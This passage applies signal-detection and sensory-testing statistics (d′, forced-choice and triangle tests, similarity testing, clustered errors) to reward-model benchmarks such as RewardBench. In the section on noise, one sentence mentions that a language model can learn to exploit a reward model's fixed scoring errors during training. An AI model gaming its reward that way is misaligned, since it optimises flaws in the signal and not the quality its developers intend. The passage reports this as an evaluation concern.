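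Scores just short of perfect cause a milder version of the same problem. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists two InternLM2 reward models that score 99.2% and 98.9% on the Chat pairs of RewardBench, an older benchmark. These scores correspond to d′ values of 3.41 and 3.24. The gap of 0.3 percentage points becomes 0.17 units of d′, about sixteen times what it would be near 50%. At this level, a few mislabelled items could decide which model looks more sensitive.

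### RewardBench scores on three scales

The papers that report RewardBench and RewardBench 2 results give raw accuracy. Malik and colleagues state the 25% chance level of best-of-four but don't correct for it, and Chen and colleagues (November 2026) also report uncorrected percentages. The corrected scores and d′ values below are calculated from those percentages, with d′ found numerically from the 2-AFC and 4-AFC curves.

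The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has results on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Chen and colleagues' table gives its RewardBench score, the mean of four domains, as 93.8%, which corresponds to a corrected accuracy of 0.88 and a d′ of 2.18. Its mean on the five RewardBench 2 domains that use best-of-four accuracy is 74.4%.

A d′ of 2.18 would give about 86% on best-of-four, so the change of format alone accounts for roughly 8 points of the 19-point drop. Harder items and answers would explain the other 11. The know-or-guess formula predicts 91%, so by that formula the format would account for only 3 points. The d′ split is rough because it treats each benchmark as a single test, but it suggests that a fair part of the new benchmark's reputation for difficulty comes from adding two more wrong answers.

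The next table converts the RewardBench 2 scores of that model and of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest overall score (84.1%) in Malik and colleagues' table. Each cell gives accuracy, corrected accuracy and d′.

| Domain (items) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (495) | 93.2% / 0.91 / 2.72 | 98.4% / 0.98 / 3.56 |
| Safety (450) | 94.2% / 0.92 / 2.82 | 96.7% / 0.96 / 3.17 |
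| Factuality (475) | 73.7% / 0.65 / 1.63 | 84.6% / 0.79 / 2.12 |
| Math (183) | 70.5% / 0.61 / 1.51 | 77.6% / 0.70 / 1.79 |
| Precise Instruction Following (160) | 40.3% / 0.20 / 0.53 | 66.3% / 0.55 / 1.36 |

Within a row, the models rank in the same order on all three scales, because a higher accuracy in the same test always means a higher corrected accuracy and a higher d′. Converting the scores therefore doesn't help someone who only wants to rank reward models on one domain.

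In accuracy, the second model leads by 26 points on Precise Instruction Following, which tests constraints such as avoiding the letter "u", and by 5 points on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question. Correcting for guessing keeps that five-to-one ratio, but in units of d′ the two leads are almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.84. The Focus lead is large in d′ because mistakes fell from about 34 to 8 out of 495, and removing errors that are already rare takes a large shift between the two bell curves. Accuracy is better for counting the extra correct choices, and d′ for measuring how much further apart the scores of good and bad answers have moved relative to their noise. High d′ values are also less certain. The standard error is about 0.18 for the d′ of 3.56 and 0.13 for the d′ of 1.36, even though the 3.56 comes from three times as many items.

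The table omits RewardBench 2's sixth domain, Ties, because its score combines accuracy with a comparison of margins and has no 25% chance level. *VERA* (2026), which describes a method for adapting LLM judges, used plain selection on the Ties items instead and warns that its results aren't comparable with the published ones.

Tied ratings are less of a problem in the other domains. When an LLM judge gives the good answer and one bad answer the same top rating, Malik and colleagues award half a point. They award a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rates every answer equally therefore scores 25%, not zero as under Zhou and Li's strict rule, so the chance correction stays valid. In a Stanford database of 188 models' responses to Malik and colleagues' items, about 2% of the entries are such fractions.

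Raw scores can mislead when a table combines benchmarks with different formats. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares more than twenty reward models and judges, averaging their RewardBench 2 scores with results from other benchmarks, including pairs from RMB. The reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 66.5% on RewardBench 2 and 64.6% on the RMB pairs, which suggests similar, middling performance on both. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.55 and 0.29, and the values of d′ are 1.37 and 0.53, so the model is much closer to guessing on the pairs. A raw average hides this difference and depends partly on how many benchmarks of each format it includes.

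### Thirty-five per cent on 160 items

LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 scores 35.0% on Precise Instruction Following, the lowest of the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' main table, but over 90% on Safety and Focus. Could a model that guessed at random score 35% by luck?

A reward model that gets 56 of 160 answers right (35%) is probably not just guessing. A guesser would average 40 and would reach 56 or more only about three times in 1,000. The 95% likelihood interval for accuracy runs from 27.9% to 42.6%. Corrected for guessing, the estimate is 0.13, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.23, and d′ is 0.36, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.60.

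So the model very likely has some ability to spot a violated instruction, but its d′ could be close to zero or about as high as the 0.53 of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The estimated d′ of 0.36 would give 60% accuracy on pairs. Because this model was picked out for having the lowest of 21 scores, bad luck probably contributed to its result, and it might do slightly better on a fresh set of items.

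### Are the three wrong answers interchangeable?

The 4-AFC curve assumes that the scores of the three wrong answers vary independently and follow the same normal distribution. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the benchmark's builders obtained the wrong answers.

It is most plausible for Precise Instruction Following. Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so that they would be similar in quality apart from whether they followed the instruction. For Factuality, they mixed wrong answers containing natural mistakes, which a language model made by itself, with wrong answers from models told to insert subtle errors. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. An item with one natural mistake and two inserted ones may therefore have one wrong answer that is hard to reject and two that are easier.

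The effect on d′ can be large. If two of the three wrong answers were so poor that they never won, the item would in effect be a choice between two answers, and the 73.7% that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored on Factuality would mean a d′ of 0.90 instead of 1.63. The true value is presumably somewhere in between, and we could estimate it from the scores of the individual answers but not from the benchmark's overall percentages.

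Wrong answers can also be too similar to each other. One Math item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. All three wrong answers call it obtuse, although no angle exceeds 90°. A reward model that misses this error in one answer will probably miss it in the others, so the three scores are correlated and give the model fewer than three independent chances to err. As with the weak rivals, the 4-AFC curve then overstates d′.

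The chance level can depend on how a judge compares the answers. *RM-OPD* (2026), a method for training reward models that generate written judgments, splits each best-of-four item into three comparisons between the good answer and a bad one, and counts the item as correct only if all three comparisons are correct. For a reward model that gives each answer one fixed score, this is the same as best-of-four. But a judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would succeed only one time in eight. With that chance level, a score of 35% gives a corrected accuracy of 0.26, twice the 0.13 obtained with the usual chance level.

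## Detecting small true differences

A company can use almost any discrimination test on two lemonades that taste very different, but when they barely differ, the choice of test can determine whether the company can afford the experiment. At δ = 1, tasters score 26 percentage points above chance in the 2-AFC test, but only 8 points above chance in the triangle and duo-trio tests. The ratio between these margins grows as δ shrinks.

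### Straight lines and parabolas

For a small δ, we can replace each psychometric function with the first term of its expansion around zero. The 2-AFC curve is Φ(δ/√2), and near zero Φ rises in a nearly straight line with slope φ(0) = 0.399. That gives

$$P_{\text{2-AFC}} \approx \tfrac12 + \frac{0.399}{\sqrt2}\,\delta = \tfrac12 + 0.282\,\delta.$$

The 3-AFC curve has the same initial slope. Differentiating its integral at δ = 0 gives $\int z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^2\,dz$, which is a third of the average value of the largest of three standard normal impressions. That average is 0.846, so the slope is 0.282. For four items, the same reasoning gives a slope of 1.029/4, or 0.257.

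The duo-trio formula behaves differently. If $a = \Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)-\tfrac12$ and $b = \Phi(\delta/\sqrt6)-\tfrac12$, the formula simplifies to ½ + 2ab. Both $a$ and $b$ are roughly proportional to δ, so their product is proportional to δ²:

$$P_{\text{duo-trio}} \approx \tfrac12 + 2(0.282\,\delta)(0.163\,\delta) = \tfrac12 + 0.092\,\delta^2.$$

In the triangle formula, δ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the first-order changes cancel. The second-order terms leave

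$$P_{\text{triangle}} \approx \tfrac13 + \frac{\sqrt3}{6\pi}\,\delta^2 = \tfrac13 + 0.092\,\delta^2.$$

The effect depends on the square of δ because the taster isn't told which quality to compare. A taster looking for the odd cup does equally well whether B is slightly sweeter than A or less sweet by the same amount, so the curve must be symmetric around δ = 0 and, if it is smooth, flat there. In a forced choice, where the taster is asked which lemonade is sweeter, swapping the lemonades turns right answers into wrong ones, so the curve can have a nonzero slope at δ = 0.

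### The number of trials

To plan a test, an experimenter usually fixes two error rates. A one-sided error of 5% means that pure guessers would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that tasters with the stated δ would pass 80% of the time. If $p_0$ is the chance level and $p_A$ the expected accuracy, the normal approximation in Christensen gives the number of trials as

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}}{p_A-p_0}\right)^2.$$

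The denominator is the expected accuracy minus the accuracy from guessing. The number of trials grows as 1/δ² when this difference is proportional to δ, and as 1/δ⁴ when it is proportional to δ². For a 2-AFC test with δ = 0.2, the expected accuracy is 55.62%, so the fraction is 1.241/0.0562, and squaring it gives about 487 trials. The table gives the results for all four tests, calculated from the full curves.

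| δ | 2-AFC | 3-AFC | Triangle | Duo-trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 16 | 198 | 226 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 65 | 2,740 | 3,090 |
| 0.2 | 487 | 418 | 103,000 | 115,000 |

At δ = 0.2, tasters in a triangle test answer correctly only 0.37 percentage points more often than they would by guessing. Even at δ = 1, a panel of 30 that needs 15 correct answers would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

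Exact binomial calculations give slightly larger sample sizes, and they show that adding trials can lower the power. For a triangle test with d′ = 0.9, Christensen finds that 297 trials are enough for 80% power, against 291 by the approximation. But 300 trials give a power of only 77%, because the number of correct answers needed for significance goes up in whole steps. Power stays above 80% only from 318 trials onwards.

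Reward model benchmarks test whether a model scores the better answer higher, so they have the favourable kind of curve. The best-of-four format that Malik and colleagues use would need about 415 items to detect a δ of 0.2, compared with 487 pairs. However, those items would require about 1,660 answers instead of about 970. If good answers and labels are expensive, pairs are the cheaper way to test whether a reward model is better than guessing.

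### Four cups, or cups in pairs

Sensory scientists have looked for tests that waste less information but still don't name the quality being compared. The best known is the tetrad test, in which the taster gets two cups of each lemonade and sorts the four into two matching pairs. Guessing succeeds one time in three, as in the triangle test. If the taster's impressions fall on a single line, the taster groups the two lowest and the two highest. For small δ, the probability that this grouping is right is about 1/3 + 0.184δ². The curve is still flat at zero, but it rises twice as fast as the triangle curve. A δ of 0.2 would take about 26,000 trials, a quarter of the triangle figure, and a δ of 1 would take 56.

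The extra cup could also tire the tasters or overload their memory, which would lower δ. Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, found a smaller δ with four cups, but the tetrad test was still more powerful. By the expansions above, the triangle test would match its power at small δ only if the fourth cup reduced δ by about 29%, since 0.71² is about one half. Ennis and Christensen (2014), in *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests*, found that the tetrad test is also more powerful in theory than a test in which people rate how different two samples are. This holds for the differences likely to matter in consumer research, unless the tetrad test's two additional samples add a lot of noise.

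In the specified tetrad test, the taster knows which quality to judge and picks the two strongest of four cups. It would need about 400 trials at δ = 0.2, compared with 487 for 2-AFC. Ennis and Jesionka had argued that such a small gain didn't justify using four samples. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* disputes this with a large experiment in which the specified tetrad was significantly more sensitive than 2-AFC.

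Another approach is to serve the samples in ordered pairs. Bi and Kuesten (2020), in *Review and development of Thurstonian models for the triangle and duo‐trio methods*, developed versions of both tests that use AB and BA pairs, and found them about as powerful as the ordinary tetrad. A short calculation makes this plausible. If people attend to the change within each pair, the average change is δ for an AB pair and −δ for a BA pair. These averages are 2δ apart, and the noise in each change has a standard deviation of √2, so the effective distance is √2 × δ. Putting that into the triangle expansion doubles the coefficient to 0.184, the same as for the tetrad. Bi and Kuesten recommend the paired tests for visual or manual inspection, where fatigue is less of a problem than with food.

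### Why a non-significant result does not show similarity

A company often hopes to find no difference, for example when it wants to switch to a cheaper sweetener without customers noticing. A non-significant result in a difference test does not prove that the products are alike, but ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2004), an edition of a triangle test standard that is no longer current, comes close to recommending that experimenters treat it as proof. The experimenter first picks the largest acceptable proportion of discriminators and the risk of missing it, then looks up how many assessors to recruit. If there are too few correct answers to reach significance, the experimenter concludes that the products are "sufficiently similar".

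In *Best practices in sensory equivalence testing*, Castura (2010) simulated this procedure for products that 10% of people could tell apart. The procedure classified the products as similar 60% of the time with 54 triangle tests, but only 3% of the time with 540. ASTM's table requires 54 assessors when the limit is 30% discriminators, α is 10% and β is 5%. The simulated products were well within that limit, yet the procedure almost never classified them as similar in the larger, more precise experiment.

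A similarity test avoids this by reversing the hypotheses. The experimenter chooses a limit δ₀ and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large:

$$H_0:\ \delta \ge \delta_0 \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_A:\ \delta < \delta_0.$$

The products pass only if tasters give surprisingly few correct answers. Christensen uses the example of a duo-trio test with 100 trials and a limit of one third on the proportion of tasters who can tell the products apart. At that limit, the probability of a correct answer is ½ + ½ × ⅓, or two thirds. The chance of 58 or fewer correct answers is then 4.2%, and the chance of 59 or fewer is 6.4%, so at the 5% level the products pass with 58 or fewer.

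If there is no difference between the products, they pass 96% of the time. If one fifth of people can tell them apart, which is still within the limit, the products pass only 38% of the time. The limit also allows a fairly large difference. It is set at two thirds correct in a duo-trio test, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.52, and a taster with that d′ would be right on 86% of 2-AFC trials.

A smaller limit requires more data. A 2-AFC test with a limit of δ₀ = 0.2 and the same error rates as before needs about 485 trials if the lemonades are identical. If the true δ is 0.1, it needs about 1,950, because it has to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2 rather than 0 from 0.2.

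An experimenter can reach the same conclusion from a confidence interval. If the whole 90% interval lies below the limit, the similarity test is significant at the 5% level. When analysts compare the d′ values of two products and either could be higher, they need to show that the difference lies between −δ₀ and δ₀. They do this with two one-sided tests (TOST). In an example from *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, two samples have d′ values of 2.49 and 2.08, with a limit of 1. The p-values are 0.0001 and 0.052, so the analysts can claim similarity at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.20 to 1.01, slightly past the limit.

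### Choosing a limit that matters to consumers

Statistics cannot determine the limit. ASTM calls a proportion of discriminators below 25% small and one above 35% large, but what these proportions mean depends on the test. For example, 25% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5 in the triangle test and about 0.56 in the 3-AFC test. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* gives rules of thumb for d′, with 0.5 to 1 as a small difference, 1 to 2 as moderate and anything above 2 as large. It adds that no single value is meaningful for every application.

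Benoît Rousseau proposed setting the limit for other tests with a same-different test, in which consumers try two samples and say whether they are the same or different. A model of the test assumes that each person answers "different" when the momentary distance between their impressions of the two samples exceeds a threshold τ. The analyst estimates τ from the answers and uses it as the limit, on the grounds that consumers treat smaller distances as no difference.

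The proposal has had trouble with real data. In *Thurstonian-derived models, covariates, and consumer relevance*, Castura, King and Findlay (2017) pointed out that all the published studies had used simulations. They later had 292 untrained people press polyurethane foams by hand, with each person completing six same-different and six tetrad tests. In *Does the τ estimate from same-different test data...* (2019), they report that the estimated differences between the same foams were larger in the same-different test than in the tetrad test. A τ from the same-different test therefore can't serve as a limit in the tetrad test without adjustment. They also question whether the two tests measure distance on the same psychological scale, which is a problem for the wider claim that d′ does not depend on the method.

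Kim, Sim and Lee (2015), in *Affective discrimination methodology*, linked discrimination to preference. They asked people which of two samples they preferred before each of eight duo-trio tests, and used the preferred sample as the reference. This let them identify people with a genuine preference, who discriminated better than people in an ordinary duo-trio test. A difference more clearly matters if it changes what people choose than if they can only detect it.

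### When one taster answers several times

Companies save money by giving each taster several trials. ASTM advises against pooling answers from these repeated trials, partly because they represent fewer people than the same number of answers from different tasters. The statistical effect of pooling depends on what the company is trying to show.

The starting assumption in a difference test is that nobody can taste a difference, so every taster has the same chance of answering correctly and the ordinary binomial test keeps its stated error rate. In a similarity test, the starting assumption is that people can taste a difference, and some may taste it far better than others. Christensen warns that the binomial test may then declare products similar too easily.

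Suppose 10 people each do 10 duo-trio trials, with the same limit and threshold of 58 correct answers as before. Suppose also that a third of the population always tastes the difference and everyone else guesses, which puts the products exactly at the limit. A panel of 10 will sometimes include only one or two people who can taste the difference. Averaged over the possible panels, the products pass about 17% of the time rather than 4%.

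The general formula shows where the extra error comes from. If each person does $k$ trials and $N$ people take part, the variance of the share correct is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Nk}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\gamma\bigr],$$

where γ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. In the example γ is 0.25, so the design effect is 3.25 and the 100 trials are worth about 31 independent ones.

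A beta-binomial model estimates γ by letting each person's probability of answering correctly vary according to a beta distribution. The chance-corrected version applies the distribution only to the part above chance, so nobody's true probability falls below the guessing rate. *Equivalence and non‐inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* (2023) offers a similarity test that makes few assumptions about how people differ, and reports only a moderate loss of power as long as each person doesn't do too many trials. It also calls the practice of inferring equivalence from a non-significant difference "heavily flawed".

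Mixed models estimate a d′ for each person. Linander (2018) builds them for paired comparisons in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*. In the simplest form, person $i$ is right with probability Φ((δ + bᵢ)/√2), where δ is the average d′ and bᵢ is that person's departure from it. Pooling everyone's answers before converting to d′ would understate the average. If δ is 1 and the departures have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled accuracy is 71.8%, which converts to a d′ of 0.82.

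### Nine comparisons from one prompt

Benchmarks have the same problem when several comparisons share a prompt. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of the roughly 1,330 prompts in *RM-Bench* (2024) has three better answers and three worse ones, in concise, detailed and markdown-formatted styles. Comparing every better answer with every worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt and about 12,000 in all.

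The 12,000 comparisons are not independent, because a reward model that misjudges the content of one prompt may get all nine comparisons on that prompt wrong. For a reward model that is right 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error would be ±0.8 percentage points if every comparison were independent, and ±2.5 if the nine comparisons on each prompt always had the same result. The real margin is probably in between.

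The rule from sensory testing that repeated trials are harmless in a difference test does not apply here, because the comparisons share answers. Even if a reward model assigned scores at random, one bad answer that scored high by chance would make three comparisons wrong. The number correct out of nine would then have a variance of 5.25, compared with 2.25 for nine independent coin flips. The design effect is 2.33, so the 12,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 5,100 independent ones for testing whether a reward model beats chance.

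The usual remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such data. In the standard formula, the deviations from the average are added up within each prompt before they are squared:

$$\mathrm{se} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x)\Bigr)^2}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if comparison $i$ on prompt $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the total number of comparisons. Evaluators can also resample whole prompts to measure how much the result varies. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which compares training objectives for reward models, averages within each prompt and then resamples both prompts and training runs.

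Ignoring such details can make standard errors much too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones. But shared material does not always produce correlated results. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming in a game engine, 84 tasks share 11 game environments, yet the correlation within environments is essentially zero and the design effect is 1.00. Evaluators therefore need to measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

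### Separating two reward models

Suppose two reward models have d′ values of 1.0 and 1.1, which means accuracies of 76.0% and 78.2% on pairs. Either might be the better one, so a two-sided test at the 5% level is appropriate. If both models score the same pairs, the number needed for 80% power is approximately

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{\psi-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the difference in accuracy and ψ is the share of pairs that exactly one of the models gets right. Pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, do not help to tell them apart.

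If the models made their mistakes independently, ψ would be 35% and the comparison would need about 6,000 pairs. Two reward models usually make mistakes on many of the same pairs, so they may disagree less often. If ψ is 10%, about 1,700 pairs are enough. An evaluator needs a paired analysis to get this reduction, because comparing only the two overall percentages ignores which pairs the models disagree on.

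A gap of 0.1 in d′ is harder to detect when accuracy is near 100%. With independent mistakes, separating d′ values of 0 and 0.1 takes about 4,900 pairs, but separating 3.0 and 3.1 takes about 32,000, because the accuracies are then 98.3% and 98.6%. If the pairs are clustered, all these numbers have to be multiplied by the design effect for the difference between the models.

Most benchmarks are too small for such comparisons. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has between 767 and 1,074 pairs in each domain and reports margins of about ±3 percentage points for each model. Its rankings may be robust, as it claims, where the gaps are large, but a two-point gap would usually go undetected. In Malik and colleagues' Precise Instruction Following domain, which has 160 items, two models scoring around 40% with independent mistakes would need a true gap of about 15 points to be told apart reliably.

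Power calculations also depend heavily on how often the two models are assumed to disagree. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one model is right and the other wrong. For an improvement from 50% to 60%, it reports a power of over 99% with 373 pairs and about 90% with 156. The 90% figure is correct if the models disagree on about 16% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on half of the pairs, and the power would be about 79% with 373 pairs and 43% with 156.

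Comparing many models can also produce false positives. The 21 models in Malik and colleagues' main table form 210 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, we would expect about ten comparisons to be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language model evaluations, runs every comparison and adjusts the p-values for the number of comparisons.

A developer may instead want to show that two models are practically the same, for example after compressing a reward model. A non-significant McNemar test does not show this, as *VeriContest* (2026), a programming benchmark, acknowledges of its own results. The developer has to decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then apply the two one-sided tests. If the original and compressed models disagree on 5% of pairs and are equally accurate, showing that their accuracies differ by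 less than one percentage point takes about 4,300 independent pairs.

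## Where the noise lies in a reward model

The d′ values calculated so far for reward models rest on a theory about tasters, whose impressions of the same food change from one taste to the next. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* lists physical reasons for those changes. Saliva dilutes the food by varying amounts, the receptors adapt, and the taster has to compare the current sample with a memory of an earlier one. The food itself may also be uneven. An ordinary reward model has no counterpart to these changes in the taster. It turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, as Lochab and Zhang (2025) describe in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, and gives the same result for the same pair every time.

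### Repeating the same trials

Vision researchers separate an observer's internal noise from variation in the stimuli by showing the same stimuli twice. Because the stimuli are identical, any difference between the answers must come from the observer (*Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains the logic). *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* uses blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeat the first 25 in a new order. Its model adds internal noise, drawn afresh on each trial, to a part that depends only on the stimulus. The share of correct answers and the share of repeated trials with matching answers are enough to estimate the size of that noise.

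A taster with δ = 1 is right on 76% of 2-AFC trials when each lemonade is perfectly uniform. Two of the taster's verdicts on the same pair would agree 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). A reward model that is right on 76% of pairs would give the same verdict on a given pair every time, so its internal noise is zero.

The error bars stay the same. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark result into prediction noise, which comes from asking the same question again, and data noise, which comes from drawing different questions. If $p_i$ is the probability of a correct verdict on pair $i$ and $p$ is the average, the split is

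$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{prediction noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{data noise}}.$$

For the taster, every $p_i$ is 0.76, so the first term is 0.182 and the second is zero. For the reward model, each $p_i$ is either 0 or 1, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.182. The total is the same, and the binomial standard errors and sample sizes still apply if the evaluator draws pairs independently. For the reward model, the standard errors describe how much the result would change with new pairs. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness and get 50 and 52 right. A fresh set of questions would typically move either score by about 5, so a lead of two is little evidence that one model is better.

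LLM judges can have both kinds of noise. In Wang's comparisons of language models on many benchmarks, prediction noise was usually the larger part when both models answered the same questions. Averaging repeated runs can therefore make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it cut the smallest detectable difference from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Averaging would not help with a fixed reward model, because it gives the same response the same score every time.

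A few reward models can give the same input different scores on different runs. The one in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards (2026)* adds random noise to images before scoring them, so which image in a pair scores higher can change. In a test on 1,000 pairs, more added noise made the scores vary more, but the rankings changed only mildly. Researchers can also estimate how uncertain an ordinary reward model's scores are by randomly switching off parts of its network, which makes the scores vary. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.

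### Which variation counts as noise

If the scores are fixed, the bell curves have to describe variation between answers, rather than between repeated impressions of the same answer. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a score as a linear function of an answer's true quality plus a noise term. It explains in a footnote that this noise is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, and behaves like a random variable only because the answers are drawn at random. The spread of scores among equally good answers to a prompt takes the place of the taster's noise, since some of those answers happen to have wording or formatting that the reward model scores highly.

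This kind of noise does not average out over repeated trials as a taster's does. A taster's judgment of sweetness may change from one sip to the next, but a reward model that overrates a certain phrase will do so whenever the same answer comes up. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that a language model can learn to exploit such errors during training.

Differences in score level between prompts don't count as noise in pairwise accuracy. *Poolwise (2026)* shows that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves all comparisons within that prompt unchanged. However, this shift can greatly change which answers a developer selects when pooling answers to many prompts and keeping, say, the highest-scoring 30%.

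Suppose that good answers to a prompt score one standard deviation above bad ones, so δ = 1, and that the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation three times as large. The reward model still ranks 76% of pairs correctly within a prompt. But when a good answer to one prompt is compared with a bad answer to another, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 9 + 9), or 4.47, and the good answer scores higher only Φ(1/4.47), or 59%, of the time. An AUC calculated over answers to many prompts includes such comparisons, so it can make a reward model look much less sensitive than it is when choosing between answers to the same prompt.

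### Calculating d′ from margins

The margin leaves out the differences between prompts automatically, because it subtracts one score from another for the same prompt. If the margins in a benchmark follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation $s$, the reward model is right whenever the margin is above zero:

$$P(\text{margin} > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right).$$

The 2-AFC curve gives the same probability as Φ(d′/√2). Setting the two equal gives

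$$d' = \sqrt2\,\frac{\mu}{s}.$$

With μ = 1 and $s$ = 1.5, accuracy is Φ(0.667), or 74.8%, and d′ is 0.94. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply both μ and $s$ by ten and leave d′ unchanged, so we can use d′ to compare reward models with very different scales.

The √2 appears because a margin combines the noise of two scores. If those scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, then $s$ = √2σ and d′ is μ/σ. Viswanathan and colleagues derive the same result without calling it a 2-AFC formula. They give accuracy as Φ(ρ/√2), where ρ is the gap in score between good and bad answers divided by the noise, so their ρ is δ. They assume equal noise for good and bad answers but expect it to differ in practice.

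Margins carry more information than right-or-wrong verdicts. With 100 pairs and the values above, the standard error of d′ is about 0.16 if the evaluator estimates d′ from normally distributed margins and 0.19 if the evaluator uses accuracy. About 150 pairs marked only right or wrong would match the precision of 100 margins. Margins also give a finite d′ when a reward model makes no mistakes. If 100 correct pairs have a mean margin of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimate is 4.24, but it depends entirely on the normal curve being accurate far from the data.

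That assumption needs checking, and the evidence for it is mixed. *BEACON* (2025), which uses one reward model to decide when to stop generating answers, finds that the scores for a single prompt are often roughly normal but sometimes skewed, and that their mean and variance differ from prompt to prompt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and finds that the scores need not be normal. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models' scores across whole datasets are usually not close to a standard normal curve.

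The spread of scores can also vary by domain. Lochab and Zhang add a component to a reward model that estimates a distribution of plausible scores instead of a single score. On selected parts of RewardBench, the variance of these distributions for preferred answers averaged 3.14 for Chat and 1.18 for Chat Hard. The same margin between two scores may therefore be stronger evidence of a real difference in one domain than in another.

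None of these checks tests the margins directly, and the margins could be closer to normal than the scores are. But a few bad outliers would make the formula inaccurate. For example, if 90 pairs have a margin of +1 and 10 have a margin of −5, accuracy is 90%, which converts to a d′ of 1.81. The mean margin is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.8, which gives a d′ of 0.31. Comparing the two estimates is a quick test of whether the normal model fits. If they differ, the one based on accuracy is safer for judging how often the reward model picks the better answer, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margins.

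### Thurstone and Bradley-Terry

Reward models learn from a different curve. In Thurstone's general formula, which *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation (2025)* sets beside the Bradley-Terry formula, item A beats item B with probability Φ(z), where

$$z = \frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}.$$

Here $m$ is the mean of an item's impressions and $v$ is their variance. Bradley-Terry has the same structure but replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences (2026)* derives it as the case in which the noise in the difference is logistic with a scale of 1. That noise has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. The logistic curve at a given lead almost equals the standard normal curve at that lead divided by about 1.70.

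| Lead in score | Bradley-Terry | Normal curve, Φ(lead/1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% |

The Bradley-Terry and normal curves never differ by more than one percentage point. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package (2021)* chooses Bradley-Terry partly because it gives nearly the same estimates and is easier to compute. The relative difference is larger in the tails. At a lead of six points, the probability of an upset is about 1 in 400 under Bradley-Terry and about 1 in 4,700 under the normal curve.

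The noise in these training formulas comes from the people who label the data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each annotator has a bias that shifts the apparent value of each answer. If the difference between the biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and if it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's model. Under Bradley-Terry, a one-point lead therefore predicts that 73% of choices would favour the higher-scoring answer. The 74.8% in the example with μ = 1 is instead the share of benchmark pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

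Noisier annotators can also change the scale of the scores. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) writes the probability of a preference as $F(\beta\Delta)$, where Δ is the margin, $F$ can be logistic or normal, and β is larger when the noise is smaller. The paper concerns DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Only the product βΔ affects the probability, so a margin of 1 can't be interpreted without knowing β. Dividing μ by $s$ removes this problem as well.

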